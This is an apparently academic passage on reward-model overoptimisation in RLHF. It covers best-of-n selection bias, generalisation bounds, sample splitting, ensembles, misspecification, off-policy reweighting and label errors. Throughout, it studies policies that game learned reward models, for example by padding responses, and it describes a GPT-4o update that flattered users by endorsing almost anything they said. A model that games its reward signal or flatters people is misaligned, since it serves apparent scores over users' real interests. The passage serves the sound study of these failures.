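Suppose that, for a given prompt, the true reward and the reward model's error are independent standard normal variables under the reference policy. The score is their sum, so it has variance 2. Since the two parts have the same distribution, a response with score s has an expected true reward of s/2 and an expected error of s/2. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The response selected by best-of-1,000 sampling therefore has an expected score of 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6, with an expected true reward and an expected error of about 2.3 each.

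| n | Expected score | Expected true reward | Expected true reward if annotators select perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

At n = 1,000, the score overstates the true reward by 2.3, and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 5.8. The correlation ρ is only 0.10, but the square root in the identity is 22. If annotators select by true reward, the square root is still 22, but ρ and the mean error are both zero.

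The expected true reward nevertheless keeps rising with n. Let m(s) be the expected true reward of responses with score s. A larger n makes the winner's score more likely to exceed any given value, so the expected true reward can fall only if m(s) decreases over some range of scores. Here m(s) = s/2, which never decreases. Tripling the standard deviation of the errors changes m(s) to s/10. Best-of-1,000 then has an expected score of 10.2 and an expected true reward of only 1.0, but the expected true reward still rises with every extra draw.

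In the padded-response example, m(s) equals s for ordinary responses, which score up to 0.7, and drops to 0 at s = 1. m(s) can fall like this if errors depend on the true reward, as in Kwa and colleagues' example, or if they have heavy tails. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, selection explains why scores exceed true rewards, but not overoptimisation.

### Policies fitted to a finite set of prompts

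Developers train a policy on a finite set of prompts and favour the policy with the highest average reward on them. Uniform convergence theory addresses this kind of choice, made after seeing the data. If the reward is a fixed function, each policy has an expected reward on each prompt. If the prompts are also independent draws from a distribution that the policy does not affect, the theorems apply with policies in place of reward models and prompts in place of preference pairs.

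The responses depend on the policy, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows how to handle this. A language model can sample each token by adding independent Gumbel noise to the temperature-scaled score of every possible token and picking the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The prompt, the noise and the policy together determine the response, and the noise has the same distribution for every policy. The pairs of prompts and noise are therefore i.i.d. however far the policy moves. This argument requires a reward for every response that a new policy might produce, which a program that checks answers can supply but a fixed set of human comparisons cannot.

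The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with automatic checks and then distilled the result into a much more compressible student. The student changes the original model through only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound uses the length b of this description in bits, as in the compression bounds for reward models. For m training prompts, with accuracy measured on 4,096 of them and 64 responses to each, the guaranteed accuracy on new prompts is, at 95% confidence, the measured accuracy minus

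√(ln 60/8,192) + (1 + 1/8) · √((b·ln 2 + 2·ln b + ln 60)/2m).

| Task | Training prompts | Description length (bits) | Measured minus guaranteed accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.4 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy, so the bounds prove that training improved performance on unseen prompts. Compression reduces the students' accuracy to 84–97% of their teachers'. The bounds depend on very large prompt sets. With 10,000 programming prompts and the same description length, the gap would be about 41 points.

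Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use algorithmic stability, which avoids a supremum over all policies. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training prompt hardly changes the trained policy's objective on any prompt. Stability implies that average performance on the training prompts is close to expected performance on new ones. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features, with parameters θ*, and that developers can observe it for any response. Under the usual KL-penalised objective, with n training prompts, the gradient at parameters θ is

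V(θ) · (θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient is zero at θ* whichever prompts developers collect, because the exponentially tilted policy with parameters θ* is optimal for each prompt separately. If V(θ) is always invertible, θ* is the only stationary point, and training to convergence recovers it exactly.

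Their theorem gives a number of prompts that makes this likely. With 32 features, and feature vectors and θ* of length at most 1, that number is at least 60 million at 95% confidence. A second theorem allows V(θ) to be singular but assumes that the directions it misses contribute at most order 1/n to any feature vector. The learned policy's shortfall is then of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms, and does not depend directly on the number of features. To guarantee the same rate, gradient ascent needs about n² steps and stochastic gradient ascent about n⁴, which for 10,000 prompts is 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall still shrinks at the predicted 1/√n rate.

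Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF can produce policies that generalise from limited feedback, but their theorem uses no human feedback because it assumes the reward is known. The verifiable-reward bounds also treat the reward as a fixed, known function. If developers replaced the checker with a learned reward model, the same bound would hold for the model's scores. A policy that pads every response would score 1 on every training prompt. With the programming task's prompt count and description length, the bound would guarantee an average score of at least 0.92 on new prompts, even though the true reward would be 0 on all of them. Such theorems guarantee that the policy's behaviour carries over to new prompts, including any exploitation of the reward model.

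### How much information a selection uses

Policy optimisation also resembles repeated analysis of one dataset, because each new policy depends on the scores that earlier policies received. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies an analyst who asks for the expected values of many functions and chooses each function after seeing earlier answers. The sample size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of functions if the analyst fixes them all in advance, but in proportion to that number if the analyst chooses them adaptively and receives plain sample averages.

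One round of adaptation can considerably inflate measured accuracy. Suppose developers test 1,000 models that guess at random on the same 10,000 held-out comparisons, reverse the predictions of those that score below 50%, and combine all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined model will be right on about 60% of the held-out comparisons but only 50% of new ones. For 1,000 models fixed before testing, every measured accuracy would be within 2.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence.

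Dwork and colleagues note that adaptivity does no harm if the sample is large enough for uniform convergence over a class containing every function the analyst might choose. When no such class is available, they propose answering the analyst's questions with a differentially private algorithm, one whose output probabilities hardly change if a single data point changes. Adding independent noise to each answer reduces the required sample size from proportional to the number of questions to roughly proportional to the square root of that number.

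Training a reward model with differential privacy would limit the influence of any one comparison. It would protect against the single unlucky label that made a rarely compared response look best in Zhu and colleagues' example. But it would not reveal how people judge padded responses if the data contained none.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the bias of a selection by the information that it uses. Let φ₁, …, φ_M be estimates from one dataset, each sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, and let μ₁, …, μ_M be their expectations over repeated datasets. An analyst looks at the data and reports estimate k. Then

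|E[φ_k − μ_k]| ≤ σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice k and the estimates. It is zero if the choice is independent of the estimates, and never more than log M. The proof applies the KL change-of-measure bound to each estimate's distribution given that the analyst selected it, then averages over the possible selections.

In the normal example, the estimates are the scores of 1,000 responses and I is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The bound on the expected score is 5.3, and the actual value is 4.6. Choosing at random among the ten highest-scoring responses reduces the information to 4.6 nats. The expected score falls to about 3.8, but the true reward also falls, from 2.3 to 1.9. The score alone does not distinguish true reward from error, so using less of its information reduces both.

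The information bound can be much smaller than a bound that covers every candidate. Suppose developers choose the most accurate of 100 reward models on 10,000 held-out comparisons. If each model is equally likely to be chosen, the bias in the chosen model's measured accuracy is at most 1.5 percentage points. If one model would be chosen on 99% of repeated test sets, and the other 99 are equally likely to be chosen on the remaining sets, the bound is 0.2 points.

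When the dataset is the preference sample, μ has to be interpreted with care. It is the score that a response or policy would receive on average from reward models trained on fresh samples of comparisons, and this can differ from the true reward. Write r for the current reward model's score, r̄ for this average and r* for the true reward. The error then splits into two parts:

r − r* = (r − r̄) + (r̄ − r*).

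The first part is specific to one training run and its data. The second part recurs every time developers repeat the procedure, and Russo and Zou's bound does not limit it.

### Sample splitting and a second reward model

If developers select a policy using one dataset and evaluate it with an independent one, the selection uses no information about the noise in the second dataset, and the bias bound is zero. Semiparametric statistics uses the same idea. Researchers in that field estimate one number of interest, such as the effect of a treatment, along with complicated functions that matter only as intermediate steps. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, consider a model

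Y = θD + g(X) + U,

where Y is the outcome, D the treatment, X a set of background variables and U noise. The aim is to estimate θ, but the estimate requires a fitted function ĝ in place of g. This adds a term

(1/√N) Σ Vᵢ(ĝ(Xᵢ) − g(Xᵢ)),

where Vᵢ is the part of the treatment that the background variables do not predict. The term must vanish as N grows for the usual confidence intervals to hold.

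If ĝ is estimated from the same observations, its errors can be correlated with their noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a ĝ that adds to g a fraction N^(ε − 1/2) of each observation's own deviation Y − g(X). When ε is small, ĝ converges to g almost as fast as 1/√N, but the term grows like N^ε. The classical remedy is a Donsker condition, which controls the largest value of the term over every function that fitting could return. That condition excludes even linear models if the number of features grows with the sample in the usual way.

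Sample splitting removes the need for a Donsker condition. Researchers fit ĝ on one half of the data and compute the term on the other half. Given the first half, ĝ is a fixed function, so the term has mean zero and a variance proportional to the average squared error of ĝ. The term therefore vanishes as long as that error does, however complex the class. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) describes fitting and averaging on the same sample as "double-dipping" and notes that splitting requires only that the fitted functions converge. To avoid wasting data, researchers can then swap the halves and average the two estimates, which is called cross-fitting.

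Developers can do something similar by splitting the preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then optimise the policy against the first model and score the policy's outputs with the second. The policy did not depend on the second half, so it cannot have favoured responses because of errors specific to the second model. On average, the second model's score on the policy's outputs is r̄. The drop from the first score to the second therefore estimates the first part of the error, r − r̄, but does not detect the second part, r̄ − r*.

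The next table shows how much this matters in the normal example with best-of-1,000 sampling. Each model's error still has a variance of 1, but some share of that variance is common to all models trained in the same way. Selecting by one model gives a score of 4.58 and a true reward of 2.29, whatever that share is.

| Share of error variance common to all models | Second model's score on the chosen responses | True reward when selecting by the average of five models |
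|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.29 | 2.96 |
| 50% | 3.44 | 2.56 |
| 100% | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If two reward models have no error in common, the second gives an unbiased estimate of the true reward of a policy selected using the first. If half of their error variance is shared, the second model reveals only half of the first's overstatement. If all of it is shared, the two models give the same scores, and the second reveals none of the overstatement. Averaging an ensemble of several models therefore improves the selection only to the extent that their errors differ.

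Even without shared errors in this example, sample splitting for reward models does not satisfy the statistical theorem's assumption that ĝ is evaluated on the distribution its training data came from. A second reward model has to score samples from the policy distribution Q, where it may be inaccurate even if its error under the training distribution P tends to zero.

### What ensembles reveal about shared errors

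*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used Gao and colleagues' set-up with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. It trained ensembles of five smaller models on identical comparisons, changing only the random seed, which determined the data order and the final layer's initial weights. This alone made the models disagree enough to be useful. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. With 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators, the improvement was up to about 75%.

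When labels were noisy, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation. Two pessimistic methods, taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty proportional to the scores' variance, prevented it in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, these methods delayed or reduced the decline in the gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

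A later replication, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold score again rose and then fell under ordinary reinforcement learning. An ensemble of three separately trained reward models improved on this, and three final layers attached to one shared network did about as well. This suggests that separate models add little useful diversity when they start from the same pretrained network. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that varied low-rank updates inside the network as well as the final layer resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only the final layer.

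Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the role of pretraining directly in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on the two preference tasks.

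The reward models agreed less about summaries that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 higher than average. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network scored those choices 1.96 higher than average, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 higher. At least 24% of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one model or its pretraining, and checking with a model that had the same pretraining would have missed more than half of that 24%. The remaining 1.68 may not all be real either, because the models learned from the same comparisons and could share errors.

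Ensembles with different pretraining also produced better policies. The next table shows how average reward, as scored by a larger evaluation model, changed on the summarisation task when the researchers reduced the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01, letting the policy move further. The ensembles average five scores.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
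|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

Every version overoptimised at the smallest size, and only the ensemble with different pretraining avoided a decline at the middle size. The evaluation model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model not trained on those data showed more cases in which reinforcement learning made the outputs worse.

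Coste and colleagues present ensembles as an effective defence against overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that they only mitigate it. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Both groups found that ensembles helped and that reinforcement learning without enough KL penalty could still overoptimise. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues used a neural network's labels and flipped some at random, and random flips lack the patterns in human preferences that every model can learn. In the summarisation data, for example, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and after reinforcement learning against an ensemble the summaries were twice as long.

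Neither experiment isolates the error from a finite preference sample, because the members of each ensemble were trained on the same comparisons. Coste and colleagues chose not to split the data because training on fewer comparisons gave worse models. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues had earlier trained two reward models on separate comparisons, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two models were pretrained on the same data, so the gap may understate the error.

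A second reward model can fail to reveal the first one's errors, as happened with lists in one dialogue task. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists, so the format did little to predict which response people chose. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the outputs from policies trained against three of the five reward models, and from the policy trained against the average of all five. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In that case, the models disagree little despite their large shared error, so penalising disagreement has almost no effect.

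## Errors that remain with unlimited data, and what reweighting repairs

Reward models trained in the same way can share errors. One cause is misspecification, where no function in the class equals the true reward. As the data grow, every model trained from that class then converges to the same wrong function. The uniform convergence theorems still guarantee that the trained model's error under the training distribution P approaches the lowest error any function in the class achieves under P, but a different function may have the lowest error under the policy distribution Q.

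### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that the lengths of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Write u for the number of standard deviations by which a response exceeds 200 words, and suppose that the true reward depends only on length:

r*(u) = u − (u² − 1)/4.

This rises until u = 2, or 300 words, and then falls. The function class contains only straight lines. If lengths have mean m and standard deviation 1 on the u scale, the line with the lowest squared error has slope 1 − m/2, the slope of the curve at the mean. With unlimited data from the reference policy, m is 0 and training returns the score u. (The Bradley–Terry loss would give a slope of about 0.9 instead of 1.)

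This line looks like a good reward model. It explains 89% of the variance in true reward under the reference policy and orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. With a KL coefficient of β, the exact solution for the optimised policy has mean length u = 1/β and the same standard deviation as the reference policy.

| Mean length (words) | KL divergence (nats) | Expected score | Expected true reward | Pairs of the policy's own responses ranked correctly | Slope of the best line for this policy |
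|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 250 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 92% | 0.5 |
| 300 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 350 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 8% | −0.5 |
| 400 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.2% | −1 |

This is overoptimisation with a sampling gap of exactly zero. More comparisons from the reference policy would only confirm that the slope is 1.

The last column suggests a remedy, which is to refit the line to the current policy's responses. If developers alternate between refitting the line and optimising the policy, with β = 1 and the KL penalty measured from the latest policy, the mean length goes from 200 to 250, 275 and 287.5 words, approaching the ideal 300. Each step has to be small enough for the line to remain a fair approximation. With β = 0.25, the mean jumps from 200 to 400 words, the refitted slope of −1 sends it back to 200, and the cycle repeats forever.

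### If the class contains the true reward

Refitting is unnecessary if the class is rich enough. Statisticians call the general problem covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes, but people judge any given input as before. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that ordinary maximum likelihood on the original data is then the best possible method, up to a constant factor, for a broad range of parametric models that contain the truth. With enough data, its excess loss on the new distribution is of order

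Tr(I_Q · I_P⁻¹)/n,

ignoring a logarithm. Here n is the sample size, and I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices under the two distributions. The inverse of I_P describes the uncertainty that the data leave about the parameters, and I_Q describes how much that uncertainty matters under Q. The density ratio between the distributions does not appear and need not be bounded.

In the length example, adding squared length as a feature puts the true reward in the class. Suppose developers could measure rewards directly, with noise of variance 1. The trace is then 3 under the reference policy and 179 under the policy that averages 400 words. With 90,000 measurements, the expected squared error on the longer responses is about 0.002. The straight line's squared error on those responses is 20, regardless of the amount of data.

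Ge and colleagues suggest that very large models bring many applications close to this favourable case. That is plausible, but closeness under P is not enough. The straight line was also close under P, ordering 99.8% of pairs correctly. The theorem also requires an invertible I_P, and a standard transformer's I_P is not invertible because the model has redundant parameters.

Ge and colleagues show that when the model class does not contain the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer in cases where weighting each training example's loss by its density ratio leads to the right one. Their guarantee for the weighted method requires the density ratio to be bounded.

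### The importance-weighted bound

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama, applies this idea to RLHF. As the number of comparisons grows, ordinary training approaches the parameters θ° that minimise the expected loss on pairs from the reference policy. But each policy update needs accurate scores for the current policy's responses, so it should use the parameters θ* that minimise the expected loss under Q. By definition,

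L(Q, θ°) ≥ L(Q, θ*),

and under misspecification the two are usually equal only before the policy has moved. The estimated reward is therefore inconsistent, and so in general is the policy gradient computed from it. Even unlimited comparisons and unlimited reinforcement learning may not lead to the best policy.

The correction is to weight each preference pair by

w = [π(chosen | x) · π(rejected | x)] / [π₀(chosen | x) · π₀(rejected | x)].

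The probability that people prefer the chosen response cancels, because it is the same under both policies. The weighted average loss on the old pairs is thus an unbiased estimate of the loss on new pairs from the current policy, and nobody has to label anything. Let θ̃ minimise the weighted loss, let W be the largest possible weight, and let C be the largest possible loss on a pair. With n pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

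L(Q, θ̃) − L(Q, θ*) ≤ 4W·R + W·C·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the reward differences. The proof repeats the bounded-differences, symmetrisation and contraction steps with w·ℓ in place of the loss ℓ. Multiplying by w can make the loss W times as large and W times as steep, so both terms acquire a factor of W.

For the linear class with norms of at most 1 and 90,000 comparisons, the right-hand side is 0.025·W at 95% confidence. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so W, the largest weight on a pair, can reach n². At n = 6 the bound is 0.91, which exceeds the loss of 0.693 nats for a model that scores every response equally. The policy's KL divergence from the original policy is still less than 1 nat at that point.

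This pessimism is partly justified. The weights in the length example have no maximum, but a standard measure of effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that a weighted sample is worth, is n divided by the average squared weight. By this measure, 90,000 pairs are worth about 12,000 for a policy that averages 250 words, and 30 for one that averages 300. A softmax gives every response some probability, so the weights are always defined, but reweighting provides no evidence about padded responses if the sample contains none.

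The researchers also compare ordinary training, which returns θ̂, with the weighted version:

L(Q, θ̂) − L(Q, θ̃) ≤ [L(Q, θ̂) − L(P, θ̂)] + [L(P, θ*) − L(Q, θ*)].

The first bracket is the transfer gap of the ordinary model. The second is the corresponding gap, in the opposite direction, for the model that is best under Q. Neither contains a term that shrinks as n grows. In the length example at 400 words, each bracket is 20 in squared error, so the bound is 40, twice the true difference of 20.

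The paper describes both brackets as positive, but in the limit of unlimited data the definitions guarantee only that their sum is not negative. If the class contains the true reward, θ̂ approaches θ*, and the brackets cancel. The comparison therefore shows how a permanent loss can arise, but the cause of that loss is misspecification.

### Experiments with nearly equal weights

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the practical method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), works in stages. It trains the policy on 100,000 generated responses, reweights the original pairs and retrains the reward model on them, then resets the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy. It also resets the optimiser and the value function, an auxiliary network that predicts rewards.

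The main experiments use summaries of Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labels 278,496 pairs and later judges the policy's summaries against reference summaries. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia 1B as the policy, the win rate over three seeds was 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning and 73.6% with three stages of OCRM. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, it increased from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were only 3 or 4 points.

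| Method (Pythia 1B, one seed) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting only the optimiser and value function | 60.0% |
| Changing only the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points come from comparing single runs, and results for the same method had a standard deviation of about 2 points across seeds. There was also no control in which the reward model was retrained with equal weights. Even with equal weights, a retrained model may not share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit in the first one.

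The weights in the language-model experiments were almost equal because the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001 to limit variance. One pair then counts twice as much as another only if its original weight was 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large. A further adjustment kept every weight below 1.0024, while a pair with an original weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰ still had a weight of 0.90. The researchers also tried exponents of up to 0.03, but the win rate did not improve. These experiments therefore barely test the theorem, which concerns an exponent of 1.

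A small illustration in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does use full weights. Actions are points in a square, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to represent them all. The true reward rose and then fell when the reward model was fixed, but with reweighting the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. This supports the theory in a setting with two-dimensional actions.

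### Why changing the KL reference helps

In the length example, changing the KL reference without refitting the line would not help. With β = 1, the mean length would rise by 50 words at every stage and pass the optimum after the second. Yet a follow-up paper, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), found that resetting the reference without reweighting raised Pythia 1B's win rate on the same task from 62.2% to 78.1%. That is higher than OCRM's 73.6%, although the follow-up used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and tuned the KL penalty. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets made almost no difference.

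In theory, the optimal policy after i resets is the same as after a single run with coefficient β/i. But neither a smaller coefficient nor a gradually decreasing one matched the resets in practice, so the benefit must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatness. Late in each stage, the gradient shrank and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell.

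Their explanation assumes that the true reward changes smoothly. If two responses are so similar that their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but their scores differ by more than 2, the reward model must be wrong about that pair. If 10% of the policy's pairs are like this, the excess Bradley–Terry loss is at least

2 · (σ(2) − σ(0.5))² · 0.1 = 0.013 nats.

A policy that settles where scores change gradually avoids such pairs. When Ackermann and colleagues penalised large gradients directly and strongly, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell below its starting value, so the policy had moved to responses on which the reward model was more accurate than on those it was trained on. This reduces the transfer gap without changing the reward model. The proof covers policies with continuous, normally distributed actions, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a score can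 be both flat and wrong. The straight line is an example of such an error, since it has no sharp peaks for the policy to avoid.

### Adapting the features

Another way to adapt without new labels is to change how the reward model represents responses. DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), trains a network with two outputs. One is the reward, fitted to labelled pairs. The other estimates the Wasserstein distance between the feature distributions of labelled and unlabelled responses. This is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Training adjusts the features to keep this distance small while ensuring that they still predict the labels.

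Their theorem measures error as the average of σ(score of loser − score of winner). If the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, it states that

error under Q ≤ error under P + (K/2) · Wasserstein distance.

Unlike the domain adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this bound has no joint-error term, and the length example shows that it needs one. In that example, responses of 200 and 400 words have equal true rewards. Suppose every training pair has responses of 200 and 395 words, every policy pair has responses of 200 and 405 words, and people always choose the better one. They then choose the longer response in the training pairs and the shorter one in the policy pairs. The line with slope 1 has an error of 0.02 on the training pairs and 0.98 on the policy pairs. Half of the responses have moved by 0.2 standard deviations, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, and the theorem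 would limit the error on the policy pairs to 0.07. The proof omits the case where a small change in one response changes which response people choose.

In practice the method can still choose useful features. Suppose one policy averages 200 words and the other 400, and a response's distance from 300 words has the same distribution under both. A reward model that used only this distance could learn the true reward exactly from the original labels. But a network could also subtract 200 words from every response longer than 300 words. This would also nearly align the two distributions and fit the original labels almost as well, but it would rank a 450-word response above a 400-word one. Unlabelled responses do not show which alignment is right. Wu and Choudhury describe the same risk with a toy task in which the network matches fruit with vegetables and learns the wrong rule.

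Most of their experiments test shifts other than a changing policy, such as transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, where average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. In one small test with a changing policy, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 227 prompts to decide which borderline requests to refuse, and adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses after every epoch. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but the task has only two outcomes, to comply or refuse, so it is much simpler than judging open-ended quality.

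### Errors in the labels

Reweighting and feature alignment both treat the labels as correct. Even a perfectly flexible reward model with unlimited data learns what annotators choose, and their choices may not fit any assignment of scores. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the scores are equal, at 0.693 nats, whereas predicting the actual proportions would give 0.637.

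The learned scores also depend on which pairs developers collect. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits both proportions exactly and predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, but only 33% do. The Bradley–Terry assumption causes this transfer gap between kinds of pair, and a richer network that still gives each response a single score would not remove it.

Gold-model experiments violate Bradley–Terry differently. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as in Gao and colleagues' work, the response with the higher gold score always wins, however small its lead. The labels then show which response is better, but not directly by how much. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly, increasing all its score differences always lowers the loss.

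Annotators can also reward answers that only look good. In the course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert notes that average users prefer longer answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy. The lecture also discusses OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model endorse almost anything users said. The update's training used a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new model, though expert testers thought it "felt off". OpenAI released the update and then withdrew it. Users preferred the new policy even when judging its own outputs, so a mismatch between P and Q cannot be the whole explanation.

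### A measurement problem or a generalisation problem

Lambert concludes that overoptimisation is a measurement problem, not a generalisation problem. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns high scores even on validation prompts, but those scores no longer track what users want.

This is right about the policy, whose exploitation of the reward model carries over to new prompts. It is less convincing about the reward model, which learned from one distribution of responses and has to score another. In gold-model experiments, overoptimisation occurs even though the labels follow the true reward by construction, so annotator error cannot be the cause. Following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, Lambert also lists among the causes a reward model's inability to fit preferences perfectly and its overfitting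 to its training set. Overfitting is a generalisation error even in the narrow sense.

The two explanations can produce identical curves. Suppose that annotators in the length example always favour longer responses, with a strength that matches the score u, while the true reward still peaks at 300 words. The straight line then models the labels perfectly under every policy, but the score and the true reward follow the same paths as in the table above.

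New labels on the optimised policy's responses would show whether annotators follow the true reward or favour length. When responses average 400 words, annotators who follow the true reward would prefer the shorter of two responses in 99.8% of pairs, and retraining on their choices would reverse the slope. Annotators who favour length would keep choosing the longer response, so retraining would not correct the error. Developers would then need a different kind of judgement, such as more careful evaluation by experts.

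## When preferences are collected while the policy changes

The literature uses "online" for two ways of sampling responses from the policy as it changes. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses it for methods that sample fresh responses from the current policy but score them with a reward model trained once, on a fixed set of comparisons. Elsewhere it usually means that annotators also label the fresh responses and developers retrain on those labels.

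With one fixed set of comparisons, the training sample stays i.i.d. and only the test distribution moves. With repeated labelling, later comparisons depend on earlier ones, so the classical uniform bounds no longer apply directly to the training data. (This differs from reusing one held-out set to answer a series of different questions.) Large developers collect data this way. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the Llama 2 project began with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added about 1.4 million during training.

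### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Song and colleagues compare direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains no separate reward model, with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward model. For the exactly optimised policy π, the reward equals β·log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the policy directly to the fixed set of comparisons.

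Suppose there are three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. A DPO policy can fail badly even if its implied rewards for the first two are within 0.01 of the truth. If both are 0.01 too low and β = 0.1, the policy gives each of these responses e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its ideal probability. The remaining 10% goes to the third response, about which the comparisons contain no information, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's guarantee requires the reference policy to cover every possible policy.

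Reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so the third response would affect the penalty immediately. If scores lie between −R and R, the optimised policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, and the reference policy has to cover only policies within that limit. This is an advantage, but it can be small. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, which still allows a single response to become 485 million times as likely.

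Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid that combines DPO with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarisation task, the hybrid raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. Fresh responses therefore help even without labels, but they cannot correct the reward.

### Martingales in place of independent terms

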